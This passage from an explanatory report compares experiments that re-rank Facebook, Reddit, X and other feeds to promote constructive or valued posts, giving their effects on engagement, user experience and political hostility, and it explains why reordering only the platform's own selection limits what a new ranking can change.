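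In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test from outside the companies. They used a browser extension to change people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The study included 9,386 people, some in a control group. Five alternative rankings promoted constructive posts, posts that both political sides might value, posts that defied political stereotypes, or reliable news.

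| Test | Length or size | Use of the service | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Over 10 million users | Engagement +5.2%, retention up | High survey ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03% | "Not interested" responses −2.6% |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to six months | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Index of good experiences −0.038 standard deviations |

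The company results are encouraging, but both surveys asked about something narrower than endorsement on reflection. A user could truthfully answer that celebrity feuds match her interests and that she intends to return, even if on reflection she wouldn't endorse watching them. Bakhshi and colleagues compared intent to return with whether users thought the video was worth their time. The correlation was 0.69 for topics such as learning and do-it-yourself projects but only 0.51 for topics such as celebrities and fashion. They also say that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users. Companies also choose which tests to publish, so failures may be missing from this record.

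In the independent test, hostility between political camps fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations, with no detectable effect on well-being. The small drop in good experiences came mainly from two rankings that inserted posts from accounts people did not follow. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in good experiences. People also spent more time on X under most of the alternatives, so X's own ranking apparently did not maximize time spent.

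Two of the five rankings only reordered posts that the platforms had already selected, typically 30 to 50 at a time. The other three also added posts from outside that selection. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also took its posts from X's engagement-based feed, partly so that they would interest the participants. Reordering alone is a strict anchor because posts outside the platform's selection cannot appear. If 30 of 50 selected posts are compulsive, a new ranking can put the 20 valued ones first, but someone who scrolls to the end still sees a feed that is 60% compulsive.
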